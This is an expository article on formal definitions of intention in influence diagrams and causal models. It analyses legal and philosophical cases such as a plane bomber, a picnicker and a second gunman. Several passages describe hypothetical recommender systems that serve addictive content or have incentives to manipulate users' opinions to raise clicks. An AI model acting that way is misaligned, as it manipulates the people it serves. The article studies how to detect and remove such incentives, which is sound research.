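# When an outcome counts as intended: formal definitions of intention in influence diagrams

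## Influence diagrams and the meaning of "intended"

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's options, the uncertain events that affect the result, and how good the result is for the agent. Decision analysts developed the notation in the mid-1970s to help people make good decisions. More recently, researchers in computer science and cognitive science have used these diagrams to try to work out, from an agent's choice, which outcomes the agent intended and which were only side effects.

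Courts ask whether a person intended an outcome, since a murder conviction can depend on the answer. The same question arises for machines. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that deception, manipulation and blame all depend on intention, yet no universally accepted theory of intention applies to artificial agents. Other computational models, such as belief-desire-intention frameworks, usually treat intention as a primitive, so the modeller specifies the agent's intentions by hand. In an influence diagram, intentions must instead be derived from the graph, the probabilities and the agent's utilities.

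The running example is someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect on the insurance. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers use "direct intent" for what a person aims at and "oblique intent" for foreseen side effects of this kind. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, takes the example from *Reform of Offences against the Person* (2015), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and could go shopping instead of planting the bomb.

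### Which kind of intention

The word "intention" has several uses, and the diagrams cover only one. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three headings: expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. Kieran Setiya's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with his own work on the entry. He intends to complete it by the end of the month, he is typing the words intentionally, and he is typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence.

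The plane owner example also illustrates all three. On Monday the owner may intend to plant a bomb on Friday, even if an arrest on Wednesday prevents it. If there is no arrest, the owner plants the bomb intentionally on Friday, unlike a baggage handler who loads the same suitcase without knowing what is in it. The owner also plants it with a further intention, which is to achieve something through the explosion.

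Philosophers disagree about how these uses are related. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply had several unrelated meanings. Michael Bratman, whose work centres on intention for the future, treats an intention as part of a plan that shapes what the person later considers and does. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nearly everyone since Donald Davidson's later work has accepted that intending is a mental state in its own right and tried to explain the other two uses in terms of it, though followers of Anscombe resist this approach.

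The formal work mostly does not address this dispute. Ward and colleagues aim to define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they connect with the agent's reasons for its choice. They distinguish it from intentional action and from intentions for the future. This restriction suits influence diagrams, which represent a choice and what follows from it but have no node for having decided earlier what to do.

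### The plane as a diagram

Influence diagrams have three kinds of node, joined by arrows that never form a cycle. A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for something the agent chooses. A chance node, drawn as an oval, stands for an event or quantity that the agent does not choose directly. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, holds a number that measures how much the agent likes the combination of values taken by the node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the one at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent will know the value at the arrow's tail before choosing.

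In the plane diagram the only square is *B*, which is 1 if the owner plants the bomb and 0 if the owner goes shopping. An arrow runs from *B* to *E*, the explosion. Two arrows leave *E*, one for the insurance payment, *I*, and one for the deaths of those aboard, *K*. Neither *I* nor *K* has an arrow to the other; they are two branches from the same stem. Three diamonds complete the picture, with arrows from *I*, from *K* and from *B*, the last for the modest pleasure of shopping. (Ashton writes *D* for the deaths and has a further node for the bomb's being on the plane, which always equals *B*.)

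Ashton sets the payment at 100 and the shopping trip at 1, and leaves the deaths at some unspecified negative number. Take that number to be −10. The owner's total utility is then

$$U = 100\,I \;-\; 10\,K \;+\; (1-B).$$

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's choice for everything it may have observed before choosing. In symbols it is a function $\pi(d \mid o)$, the probability of choosing $d$ after observing $o$, and for a deterministic policy that probability is always 0 or 1. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram yields a probability for every complete outcome $v$, that is, for every way of filling in all the nodes. With a single decision,

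$$P_\pi(v) = \pi(d \mid o)\prod_{i} P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i),$$

where the product runs over the chance and utility nodes. The expected utility of the policy weights the total utility of each complete outcome by that probability:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_v P_\pi(v)\,U(v).$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

No arrow enters *B*, so the owner observes nothing relevant and a policy is just an act. Suppose that the bomb is certain to explode, the insurer is certain to pay and nobody can survive. Planting then yields 100 − 10 = 90, and shopping yields 1. Ashton also considers a bad bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, which gives planting an expected utility of 0.015 × 90 = 1.35, still above the 1 from shopping. Planting beats shopping only while the chance of an explosion exceeds 1 in 90, or about 1.1 per cent. With the bad bomb, planting would lose if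 the owner put the deaths at −34 instead of −10.

An information link would add policies. If the owner could test the bad bomb's detonator before deciding, he would have four deterministic policies: always plant, always shop, plant only if the detonator works, and plant only if it does not. The third is the best, with an expected utility of 0.015 × 90 + 0.985 × 1 = 2.335.

### Why the setting must stay the same

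A decision-maker needs only expected utility to choose between options. Whether an outcome was intended also depends on what would have happened under another choice, which an ordinary influence diagram may not show. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1994) illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. The decision is whether to bet heads or tails, and the outcome is whether the bet wins. If the modeller leaves the coin out of the diagram, the chance of winning is one half for either bet, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the outcome, even though anyone who bet heads and lost would have won by betting tails.

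In a crooked version of the game, the organiser uses a private coin toss beforehand to decide whether the customer will win, regardless of the bet. The chance of winning is still one half for either bet, so every policy has the same expected utility as in the honest game. But changing the bet never changes the result, whereas in the honest game it always does. Seeing this difference requires holding the toss fixed and varying only the bet.

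The setting, which is one full assignment of values to the background random variables, is held fixed. This idea comes from Leonard Savage's decision theory, on which Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* later builds an account of causation. For Savage, an act and a state of the world together determine the consequence. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. If the cook breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, the result is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. The cook's decision does not affect the egg's condition.

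Howard canonical form, named after the decision analyst Ronald Howard, gives every influence diagram this structure. Heckerman and Shachter define a diagram as being in this form if it meets two conditions. First, it must be causal, meaning that once a node's parents have particular values, changing a decision makes no further difference to the node. Second, every chance node downstream of a decision must be a deterministic function of its parents. The coin diagram without the coin trivially meets the second condition because nothing is downstream of the bet, but it fails the first because the win varies with the bet.

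To convert a diagram, the modeller moves the uncertainty from each downstream node to a new parent that no decision can affect. The new parent's values are the different ways the node might respond. In an example from Heckerman and Shachter's later paper, a physician recommends a treatment to a patient. The patient may be a complier, a defier, someone who always takes the treatment or someone who never takes it. The patient's type and the recommendation together determine whether the patient takes the treatment.

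This costs the modeller something. An ordinary diagram needs two probabilities for the patient, the chance of taking the treatment if the physician recommends it and the chance if the physician does not. The four types need three, and nobody can work out the three from the two. In general, a node with $r$ possible values, whose parents can take $q$ combinations of values, may need as many as $r^q$ response types. Howard accepted the cost for a purpose unrelated to intention: he wanted to calculate what it would be worth to learn about an uncertain matter before deciding. (For the owner with the bad bomb, testing the detonator is worth 2.335 − 1.35 = 0.985.)

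In the plane example the conversion is simple. Let $\varepsilon_E$ be 1 if the bomb would explode when planted and 0 if it would not, and let $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_K$ do the same job for the payment and the deaths. Then

$$E = B\,\varepsilon_E, \qquad I = E\,\varepsilon_I, \qquad K = E\,\varepsilon_K.$$

The first equation allows two response types for the explosion, "only if planted" and "never", so it excludes a plane that explodes without a planted bomb. The insurer always pays and nobody survives an explosion, so $\varepsilon_I$ and $\varepsilon_K$ are always 1. Because the bomb is unreliable, two settings have nonzero probability.

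| Setting | Probability | Owner plants the bomb | Owner goes shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb would work ($\varepsilon_E = 1$) | 0.015 | Explosion, payment, deaths; utility 90 | None of these; utility 1 |
| The bomb would fail ($\varepsilon_E = 0$) | 0.985 | None of these; utility 0 | None of these; utility 1 |

A comparison between choices runs along a row. Moving from one row to the other changes the owner's luck as well.

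Often the actual setting is unknown. For such cases, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the standard three-step procedure: revise the probabilities of the settings given the observations, make the hypothetical change, and compute the result with the revised probabilities. If the owner planted the bomb and the plane exploded, the bomb certainly worked, and the plane would have stayed intact had the owner gone shopping instead. If the owner went shopping, this reveals nothing about whether the bomb works, so the probability that planting it would have destroyed the plane is still 0.015.

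### Structural causal influence models and interventions

Much of the recent literature uses a model in which settings fix everything from the start. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call it a structural causal influence model and trace it to a proposal by Philip Dawid. It consists of:

- an influence diagram whose arrows stand for causal relations;
- a background random variable for each node of the diagram;
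- for each node other than a decision, a function that gives its value from its parents and its background variable;
- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

A structural causal influence model requires determinism of every chance and utility node, whereas canonical form requires it only downstream of decisions. It also requires a causal reading of more arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that work on influence diagrams often requires such a reading only downstream of a decision. The model also requires the background variables to be independent, which Heckerman and Shachter do not. If a gene affects both a patient's compliance and chance of a cure, their canonical form can let the two response types depend on each other, but a structural causal influence model needs a separate node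 for the gene.

The decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which fills the gap. A policy $\pi$ and a setting $\varepsilon$ then determine the value of every variable $V$, written $V_\pi(\varepsilon)$, and expected utility becomes a sum over settings:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{\varepsilon} P(\varepsilon)\,U_\pi(\varepsilon).$$

For the owner who plants the bad bomb, this is 0.015 × 90 + 0.985 × 0 = 1.35, as before. It does not matter whether $P$ describes the owner's beliefs or the real frequencies, as long as the two agree.

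An intervention sets a variable's value or replaces its function from outside, disregarding its usual causes. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, sets a variable $X$ to a constant $x$ and is written $do(X=x)$. The value that $V$ then takes in setting $\varepsilon$ is written $V_{X=x}(\varepsilon)$. Only variables downstream of $X$ can change. In the plane example, setting *E* to 0 prevents both the payment and the deaths, even with the bomb on board. Setting *K* to 0 saves the passengers, but the plane still explodes and the insurer still pays. Switching the owner's choice within a row of the table is a hard intervention on *B*.

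Intervening is different from observing. Someone who learns that the insurer has paid can infer that the plane exploded and that everyone aboard is dead. They can infer neither if they caused the payment from outside, say by wiring the owner the money.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different one. For example, if an insurer investigates the wreck and refuses to pay for sabotage by the policyholder, $I = E\,\varepsilon_I$ becomes $I = E\,(1-B)\,\varepsilon_I$, which makes *B* a new parent of *I*. Ward and colleagues allow soft interventions to change a variable's parents in this way.

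Interventions can produce combinations that would never occur otherwise, such as an insurance payment for a plane that is still flying. Ashton asks whether the owner should get the utility of the payment then, and sees a difficulty for definitions that need a utility for every combination of values, sensible or not. In a diagram with utility nodes, the arrows determine the answer. Here the diamond for the payment has *I* as its only parent, so the money is worth 100 to the owner whether or not the plane explodes. A modeller who disagreed would have to add an arrow from *E* to that diamond. This choice can affect whether a test counts the explosion as intended.

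## Why an intended outcome must depend on a decision

An agent can intend only what it can influence, or at least thinks it can. In an influence diagram, this means that a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way, must run from one of the agent's decisions to the outcome. In the plane diagram, *B* → *E* → *K* is such a path, so the owner may have intended the deaths. If the modeller added a node for the weather at the destination, no path would lead to it from *B*, so the owner could not intend rain there.

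In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) lists a causal link among the requirements for a definition of intent that courts could use. In his example, a spectator at a football match may badly want a win but cannot intend one without believing that some available action would affect the result. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) similarly do not generally want to blame an agent for an outcome if the agent reasonably believed that the act could not affect it.

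Ashton words the requirement as if the act had to cause the result, yet he also insists that intent must not depend on success. The path condition fits both demands, because a path means only that the decision can affect the outcome, not that it did or was likely to. The owner with the 1.5 per cent bomb has the same path to the insurance money as an owner with a reliable bomb. This agrees with Ashton's view that an assassin who fires from very far away, and is unlikely to hit, still intends the death if the shot succeeds.

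### Relying on the sun

The condition may look too obvious to need stating, but a plausible test of intention goes wrong without it. Suppose that an agent can go on a picnic or stay at home. The picnic is worth 10 in sun and −5 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the probability of sun is 0.8. The picnic's expected utility is

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 7,$$

so the agent goes. In the diagram, the decision and the weather each have an arrow to the utility node, and there is no arrow between them.

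The test is whether the agent would choose differently if the outcome were impossible. If sun were impossible, the picnic would be worth −5 and the agent would stay at home. On its own, the test therefore classifies the sunshine as intended, even though the agent does not go on the picnic to make the sun shine. The picnic is worthwhile only if the probability of sun exceeds one third, so the agent is relying on good weather. A test based only on whether the choice changes cannot distinguish relying on an outcome from trying to bring it about.

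In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. This avoids the mistake of counting the weather as an intended outcome of the picnic, since the picnic makes no difference to the weather and the agent goes anyway.

The agent may still intend to *have a picnic in the sun*. This is a different node, which equals 1 only if the agent goes out and the sun shines, and the decision has an arrow to it. So the path condition doesn't rule out this sensible description of the agent's aim, provided that the modeller gives it its own node.

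Ashton builds the condition into his version of a procedure from 2015, which tests for intention by removing outcomes. The procedure begins with a list of all the nodes in the diagram, and its first step strikes off every node that has no decision among its ancestors. The weather goes at once. (Taken literally, this step would also strike off *B*, which has no decision above it. Ashton goes on to test *B* and counts it as intended, so a decision must count as its own ancestor.)

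The original definition of intention, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), does not require an intended outcome to depend on a decision. It sets three conditions on a set of intended nodes. The nodes must have the values that the agent foresees under its best policy, removing them from the diagram must change which policy is best, and no smaller set may do the same. Sunshine meets all three if removing it means that the sun cannot shine. The paper also describes intentions as containing the expected effects of actions, which would presumably exclude sunshine, but the formal definition does not rule it out. The paper's examples would not have exposed this gap because they are trolley problems, in which someone can switch a runaway trolley from one track to another, and every chance event in the diagrams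 lies downstream of a switch.

Ashton says he modified the definition because the original was "a little ambiguous" about removing nodes. He does not discuss the ancestor step, but his set-up particularly needs it because he requires diagrams in Howard canonical form, which gives the bad bomb's condition, $\varepsilon_E$, its own node. If $\varepsilon_E$ could not be 1, the owner would go shopping. Without the ancestor step, the owner would therefore count as intending that the bomb be in working order, even if someone else built it. The same problem would arise for any plan that depends on luck.

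### Correlation without influence

A decision can be strongly correlated with an outcome it does not cause. Suppose the picnicker hears a forecast before deciding, and the forecast is right nine times out of ten in both sun and rain. The morning's air pressure affects both the forecast and the afternoon's weather. After a forecast of rain, the probability of sun is 0.08/0.26, or about 31 per cent, which is just too low for a picnic. The best policy is now to go out only if the forecast is for sun.

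Someone who sees the agent leave with a hamper can infer that the probability of sun is about 97 per cent. Someone who sees the agent stay in should put it at 31 per cent. But sending the agent out regardless of the forecast would leave the probability of sun at 80 per cent. The connection in the graph is

picnic ← forecast ← air pressure → weather,

and its first arrow points into the decision. That arrow is an information link. It lets the weather's causes affect the agent's choice but gives the choice no effect on the weather.

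In a structural causal influence model, a decision can correlate with a node that is not downstream of it only through something the agent observes, because the background variables are independent of one another. Everitt and colleagues note that nodes with no path from the decision have the same probabilities under every policy. But the policy can change how well the decision predicts such a node. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender system observes whether a user prefers comedy or drama, each with probability one half, and earns utility if the user watches. One optimal policy is to recommend what the user prefers, in which case the recommendation reveals the preference. Another is always to recommend addictive content, in which case the recommendation gives no information about the preference. Neither policy changes what the user prefers, so the system does not intend the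 preference under either one.

All this assumes that the arrows represent causes, which the probabilities alone cannot guarantee. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can give the same probabilities under every policy and both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's weaker causal requirement, even though only one has an arrow from a variable to the utility it affects. In the plane case, suppose the bomb is certain to explode and the insurer is certain to pay, so the payment always equals *B*. A modeller could then draw the arrow to the owner's 100 units of utility straight from *B* and leave the payment with no outgoing arrows. Every expected utility would be correct, but the graph would wrongly imply that the money played no part in the owner's reasons.

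### What the graph can prove

For an outcome to be a reason for acting, it must also matter to the agent. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. They prove two theorems about such paths in diagrams with a single decision.

The soundness theorem holds that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then the outcome lies on a path from the decision to utility. The proof uses the requirement that an intended outcome belong to a minimal set of outcomes such that, if another policy were guaranteed to produce them too, that policy would be at least as good for the agent. Suppose that no path runs from the decision to the outcome. Then the outcome is the same under both policies in every setting, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. It can be dropped from the set without affecting the comparison, which means the set was not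 minimal. If instead no path runs from the outcome to utility, guaranteeing the outcome may change it but cannot change how well the agent does, so it can again be dropped.

In the picnic example, the weather does not count as intended because no path leads to it from the decision. Ward and colleagues give an example in which the outcome has no path to utility. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. A path leads from Bob's decision to the car, but none leads from the car to his utility, so the graph alone shows that he did not aim to destroy it.

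The completeness theorem is the converse. Whenever a graph has a path from a decision through an outcome to utility, some choice of functions and probabilities produces a model in which the agent intends that outcome. In the model used for the proof, each variable on the path has a highest and a lowest value, and each variable after the decision is high if its predecessor is high and low if its predecessor is low. Any other utility nodes are constant. The agent's policy sets the decision high, and every alternative sets it low. An alternative would normally earn the lowest utility, but if the outcome were guaranteed to be high, everything after it on the path would be high too, and the alternative would do just as well as the agent's policy. The agent therefore intends the high value of the outcome.

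Because the path condition is complete, any stricter rule about the shape of the graph would exclude some model in which the agent does have the intention. An outcome on a path still need not be intended, as the plane example shows. The owner dislikes the deaths, so *K* has an arrow to a utility node and lies on a complete path from *B*. The insurance payment is in the same position. The graph does not show that the payment adds to the owner's utility while the deaths subtract from it.

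An outcome on a path can be unintended for other reasons. An arrow allows for an effect but doesn't guarantee one, and the effects of two paths may cancel out. Even a variable that usually responds to the decision may, in a particular setting, take the same value whatever the agent chooses. Also, a path runs through a variable, whereas an agent intends particular values of that variable. Ward and colleagues use Ashton's example of a robotic surgeon that attempts a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. The surgeon intends only survival, although survival and death are values of the same variable on the path.

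Direct intent requires both a path from the decision to the outcome and a path from the outcome to the agent's utility. Oblique intent cannot require the second path, because a foreseen side effect need not matter to the agent. It should still require the first, and Ashton applies his causal-link condition to oblique intent as well. The formula in his paper on the plane bomber omits this condition. Given some other intended outcome, it counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the side effect's probability under the chosen act exceeds a high threshold. Read literally, the formula includes the next day's sunrise, which is virtually certain whether or not the owner plants the bomb. Requiring a path from the decision would exclude it.

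### Incentives to control a variable

Everitt and colleagues arrive at the same criterion while asking about something else. Their concept is the instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent's influence on a variable matters to its utility. To define it, they imagine splitting the decision's effects. The variable $X$ takes the value that it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else responds to what the agent actually does. If $U_{X_d}$ is the resulting utility and $o$ is what the agent observed, there is an incentive on $X$ when, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

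$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

A graph allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Intention has the same graphical criterion, but the two concepts can still differ in a particular model. In the example of the plane with a reliable bomb, planting the bomb yields a total utility of 90. If the owner plants it but the payment takes the value it would have had if the owner had gone shopping, the total falls to −10. If the deaths take their shopping value instead, everyone survives the explosion and the total rises to 100. Both totals differ from 90, so there is an instrumental control incentive on both the payment and the deaths. The definition requires only that the total change, whether up or down. The owner would gain from preventing the deaths, so this incentive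 gives little reason to think the owner acted to cause them.

An instrumental control incentive is a feature of the decision problem, and its definition refers to all optimal policies. Intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, instead concerns the policy the agent actually follows and the reasons for preferring it to an alternative.

A variable has value of control, an older concept, if the agent would benefit from being able to set it, even if doing so is impossible. The weather has value of control for the original picnicker, since controlling it would raise expected utility from 7 to 10, but it has no instrumental control incentive because the agent cannot influence it. The bare removal test had a similar flaw, because it did not distinguish what mattered to the agent from what the agent was trying to affect.

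Designers can use the criterion before they know how a system will behave, because it requires no numbers. Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender whose posts change a user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks. The influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to utility, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path from the influenced opinions to utility. By Ward and colleagues' soundness theorem, this also removes any intention to change those opinions, if the system acts on that diagram. The posts may still change the opinions as a side effect. The path may also return unnoticed if the model learns from users whose opinions earlier posts have already shifted.

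### When the path runs through someone else's choice

In the recommender example, the path to utility passes through a user who decides whether to click. The law sometimes treats another person's choice as breaking the causal chain, a doctrine called *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act"). According to Ashton, it applies when someone voluntarily exploits a situation the agent created, and it negates legal causation at the level of negligence. He leaves it out of his definitions because it is hard to treat in a causal framework.

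Suppose the plane owner carelessly leaves a bomb in an unlocked shed, and a neighbour with a grudge against a passenger finds it and puts it on board. In the diagram, a directed path runs from the owner's carelessness through the neighbour's choice to the explosion. Now suppose the owner hides the bomb in a suitcase, and a baggage handler loads it without knowing what is inside. In each diagram, the other person is an oval with a function that gives their behaviour from its causes. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the neighbour's deliberate act from the handler's unwitting one. The law does distinguish them, and under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is still responsible for it.

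Cutting every path at a voluntary choice would be a poor solution, because people often intend what others will freely do. Ashton reports that the English test for the civil wrong of deceit requires the defendant to intend the victim to act on a false statement. In a similar case from Ward and colleagues, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. The plan works only if the crews choose to follow the signals, and the spy plainly intends them to. Ashton also cites the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's complaint that the doctrine of intervening acts makes the law on manipulation and aiding unsatisfactory. It seems better to keep the path and treat the doctrine as a limit on *responsibility* for a result. If the owner had left the shed unlocked hoping the neighbour would take the bomb, a court might hesitate over who caused the explosion, but there would be little doubt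 about what the owner intended.

A modeller could mark the difference by drawing the neighbour's choice as a second decision node. The arrow into it would then be an information link, and whether the unlocked shed led to anything would depend on the neighbour's policy. But Ward and colleagues' theorems cover only diagrams with one decision. To apply them, the modeller would have to take the neighbour's policy as given and so draw the choice as an oval again.

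## Outcomes that are fixed whatever is chosen

Even when a directed path runs from a decision to an outcome, the choice may affect the outcome in only some settings. In the example of the plane owner whose bomb would probably fail, the passengers' lives depend on his choice only in the setting where the bomb would work.

An outcome is *fixed* in a setting if it is the same there whatever the agent chooses. In symbols, $O$ is fixed in setting $\varepsilon$ if

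$$O_{\pi}(\varepsilon) = O_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)$$

for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ open to the agent. Heckerman and Shachter define a stricter property that covers all settings at once. They call a variable *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it takes the same value for all acts. One possible state in which two acts lead to different values is enough to make the variable responsive. (Their earlier paper has the same idea under the name "fixed set".) Both papers make this a matter of what the decision-maker believes, so a mistaken agent may take an outcome to be fixed when it is not.

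Their example of a physician who recommends a treatment shows how much the two properties can differ. There are twelve possible types of patient, defined by how they react to the recommendation and to the treatment. The cure is responsive, because some patients will recover only if the physician gives the right advice. But the advice determines the outcome for only four of the twelve types. Another four always recover or never recover, with or without the treatment. The last four ignore the physician and would take or refuse the treatment regardless. For these eight types, the outcome is fixed whatever the physician recommends, although the physician usually cannot tell which type a patient is.

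Heckerman and Shachter also point out that people can, at least in principle, observe an unresponsive variable before making the decision, but not a responsive one. Decision analysts imagine a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future but must hear the decision before describing its consequences. The clairvoyant can report a fixed outcome without hearing the decision.

Whether an outcome is fixed also depends on which decisions the modeller includes. A smoker's genes are the same whether or not the smoker quits. If the model also included a decision about gene therapy, the genes would no longer be fixed.

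### Foregone and forgone

A *foregone* outcome is settled in advance, like the next day's sunrise, while a *forgone* outcome is one the agent gives up by choosing, like the owner's shopping trip. Both the sunrise and the loss of the trip are certain once the owner plants the bomb, but only the loss depends on his planting it. With a reliable bomb, the probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | If he plants the bomb | If he goes shopping | Contribution to his utility |
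|---|---|---|---|
| The sun rises the next day | 1 | 1 | None |
| He misses the shopping trip | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The passengers die | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| The insurer pays | 1 | 0 | +100 |

Ashton's formula for oblique intent uses only the first column of probabilities, so it cannot distinguish these outcomes. The missed trip, the sunrise and the deaths all count as obliquely intended. Ashton finds it "slightly strange" to call not going shopping a side effect of planting a bomb, but thinks the matter unimportant in this example.

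Excluding fixed outcomes removes the sunrise but not the missed trip. Requiring that the act cause the outcome would not remove the missed trip either, because planting the bomb is what keeps the owner from the shops. The rows for the missed trip and the deaths contain the same probabilities. The two outcomes differ in kind, because the missed trip is simply the alternative that the owner turned down, and every choice involves turning something down.

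Excluding all forgone outcomes for that reason would be a mistake. Suppose the owner's alternative was to drive his sick child to hospital, and the child is almost certain to die without treatment. The journey is forgone in the same way as the shopping trip, but few people would find it strange to hold him accountable for the death. Ashton notes that an omission can be enough for some crimes, typically where the person has a duty of care towards someone in danger. The formula therefore includes too many forgone outcomes for a court to use it alone, but a court could narrow it by asking whether the agent owed anyone the thing given up.

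None of this makes the missed trip *directly* intended, because the owner would rather have had both the trip and the money. Someone who books a dental appointment to get out of a party also forgoes an event, but does aim to miss it.

### Fixed in the setting that occurs

Ward and colleagues exclude fixed outcomes from direct intent in their Corollary 8. If an outcome is the same in some setting under all policies, the agent does not intentionally cause it in that setting, whichever policy it follows. They derive this from a theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. When no other decision would have changed the outcome, they argue, the decision was not an actual cause of it.

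They apply the corollary to their recommender system, which earns utility when the user watches. Suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, that the app records this as watching, and that no recommendation can affect whether the user falls asleep. While the user is awake, the system's addictive content determines whether they watch, and the system intentionally causes them to watch. While the user is asleep, the app would record watching whatever the system recommended, so the system doesn't intentionally cause that outcome. The two cases differ only in the setting, since the policy and the value of the variable are the same in both.

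The example also counts against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, in which an agent intends to bring about a value of a variable only if it is the best value that the agent's policy might produce. Ward and colleagues object that, if the system earns most from a sleeping user, this definition implies that the system intends the watching only when the user is asleep, the only time it has no influence.

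Ward and colleagues add a harder case to their story of the spy and the submarines. In some settings the spy's false signal never arrives, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it happens to sail into the minefield, they say, the spy does not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened regardless. But he sent the signal to get the submarine into the minefield, so it seems natural to say that he acted with that intention, and that the submarine ended up there by luck rather than because of his signal.

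The corollary is compatible with this, because it rules out only that the spy *intentionally caused* the result in the setting where the signal was lost. He sent the signal because of the other settings, where it would arrive and the submarine would follow it. Similarly, a physician who recommends a treatment to a patient who would have recovered anyway means to cure the patient, even though her recommendation does not do so. An agent may therefore be trying to bring about an outcome that is fixed in the setting that occurs. An agent who knows that the outcome is fixed in every setting has no such reason to act.

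### The burning building

Agents often face an outcome that is likely whatever they do, without being strictly fixed. In Ashton's version of an example by the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, someone is trapped with a child in a tall burning building. The child will most likely die from the fall if thrown out and from the fumes if not. Ashton does not want the person to be condemned, under a definition of intent, for an unavoidable death. Under his definition, a result is implicitly aimed at only if some other act was less likely to cause it, and here no other act was.

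This compares probabilities, which is different from checking whether the outcome is fixed in each setting. Suppose that the fall and the fumes would each kill the child with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of each other. The chance of death is then the same for either choice. In 81 per cent of cases the child dies either way, and in 1 per cent the child survives either way. In the remaining 18 per cent the child's survival depends on the choice, with throwing saving the child in half of these cases and staying in the other half. If the fall kills a child who would have survived the fumes, the death was not fixed, and throwing the child caused it.

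The person still did not intend the death, but that is because they were trying to save the child. An outcome can be intended even when every choice makes it equally likely. Someone who bets on a fair coin has the same chance of winning with heads as with tails, and plainly bets to win. Ashton's definition allows for this because it has a separate clause for results that the agent desires.

Ashton then makes the building lower, so that a thrown child might survive but a child left inside is certain to die. He says that his definition would now require throwing the child. A person with a duty of care who left the child inside would count as intending the death, because throwing the child was less likely to cause it.

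Ashton also reports an older form of the case, in which a father throws his child from a burning house to save her life, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury. Smith's answer was that nobody obliquely intends a result they are acting to avoid. Whether this covers the father depends on how one describes what happens to the child. If the result is "serious harm", with death included, it is fixed, because the child suffers it whether or not he throws her, and he is trying to limit it. If the result is "broken bones from a fall", it depends on his choice, because the child suffers it only if he throws her, and he is not throwing her to avoid it.

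### The second gunman

The hardest case for excluding fixed outcomes has a backup. A gunman shoots and kills a victim, knowing that a second gunman was waiting and would otherwise have killed the same victim at the same moment. The argument that he did not intend the death is short:

1. The victim dies whatever the gunman chooses.
2. An agent cannot intend an outcome that is the same whatever it chooses.
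3. So the gunman does not intend the victim's death.

Many people would reject the conclusion, because the shooter aimed at the victim, pulled the trigger and killed him, knowing that the shot would be fatal. If they are right, at least one of the argument's premises must be false.

The first premise holds only if the backup never fails. Suppose instead that the second gunman would miss one time in ten, that the death gives the first gunman a utility of 10, and that firing lowers his utility by 0.5. His expected utility is 9.5 if he fires and 9 if he leaves it to the backup, so he fires. The death is no longer fixed in every setting, and he has a reason to bring it about. By Corollary 8, though, he intentionally causes it only in the settings where the backup would have missed. Whether he intentionally killed the victim would then depend on whether the backup, who never fired, would have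 missed, and nobody might ever find that out. This is less plausible than the same verdict about the spy, because the gunman's bullet killed the victim, whereas the spy's signal played no part in sinking the submarine.

Defenders of the second premise can reply that an agent who cares only about the death has no reason to shoot if his backup is perfect. If the death has a utility of 10 for him and firing has a utility of −1, he gets 9 by firing and 10 by lowering his gun. Anyone who fires must want something besides the death, such as a fee or personal revenge. On this view, people call the death intended because they imagine an ordinary gunman, who has no backup or doesn't trust the one he has.

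The reply works only for an agent who weighs the downsides of acting. A furious gunman may not consider that someone else would do the killing. If firing had no downside, even a calculating gunman would be indifferent between firing and not firing, and his utilities could not explain why he fired. More seriously, the reply shows that he wants something besides the death, but he may still be aiming at the death as well.

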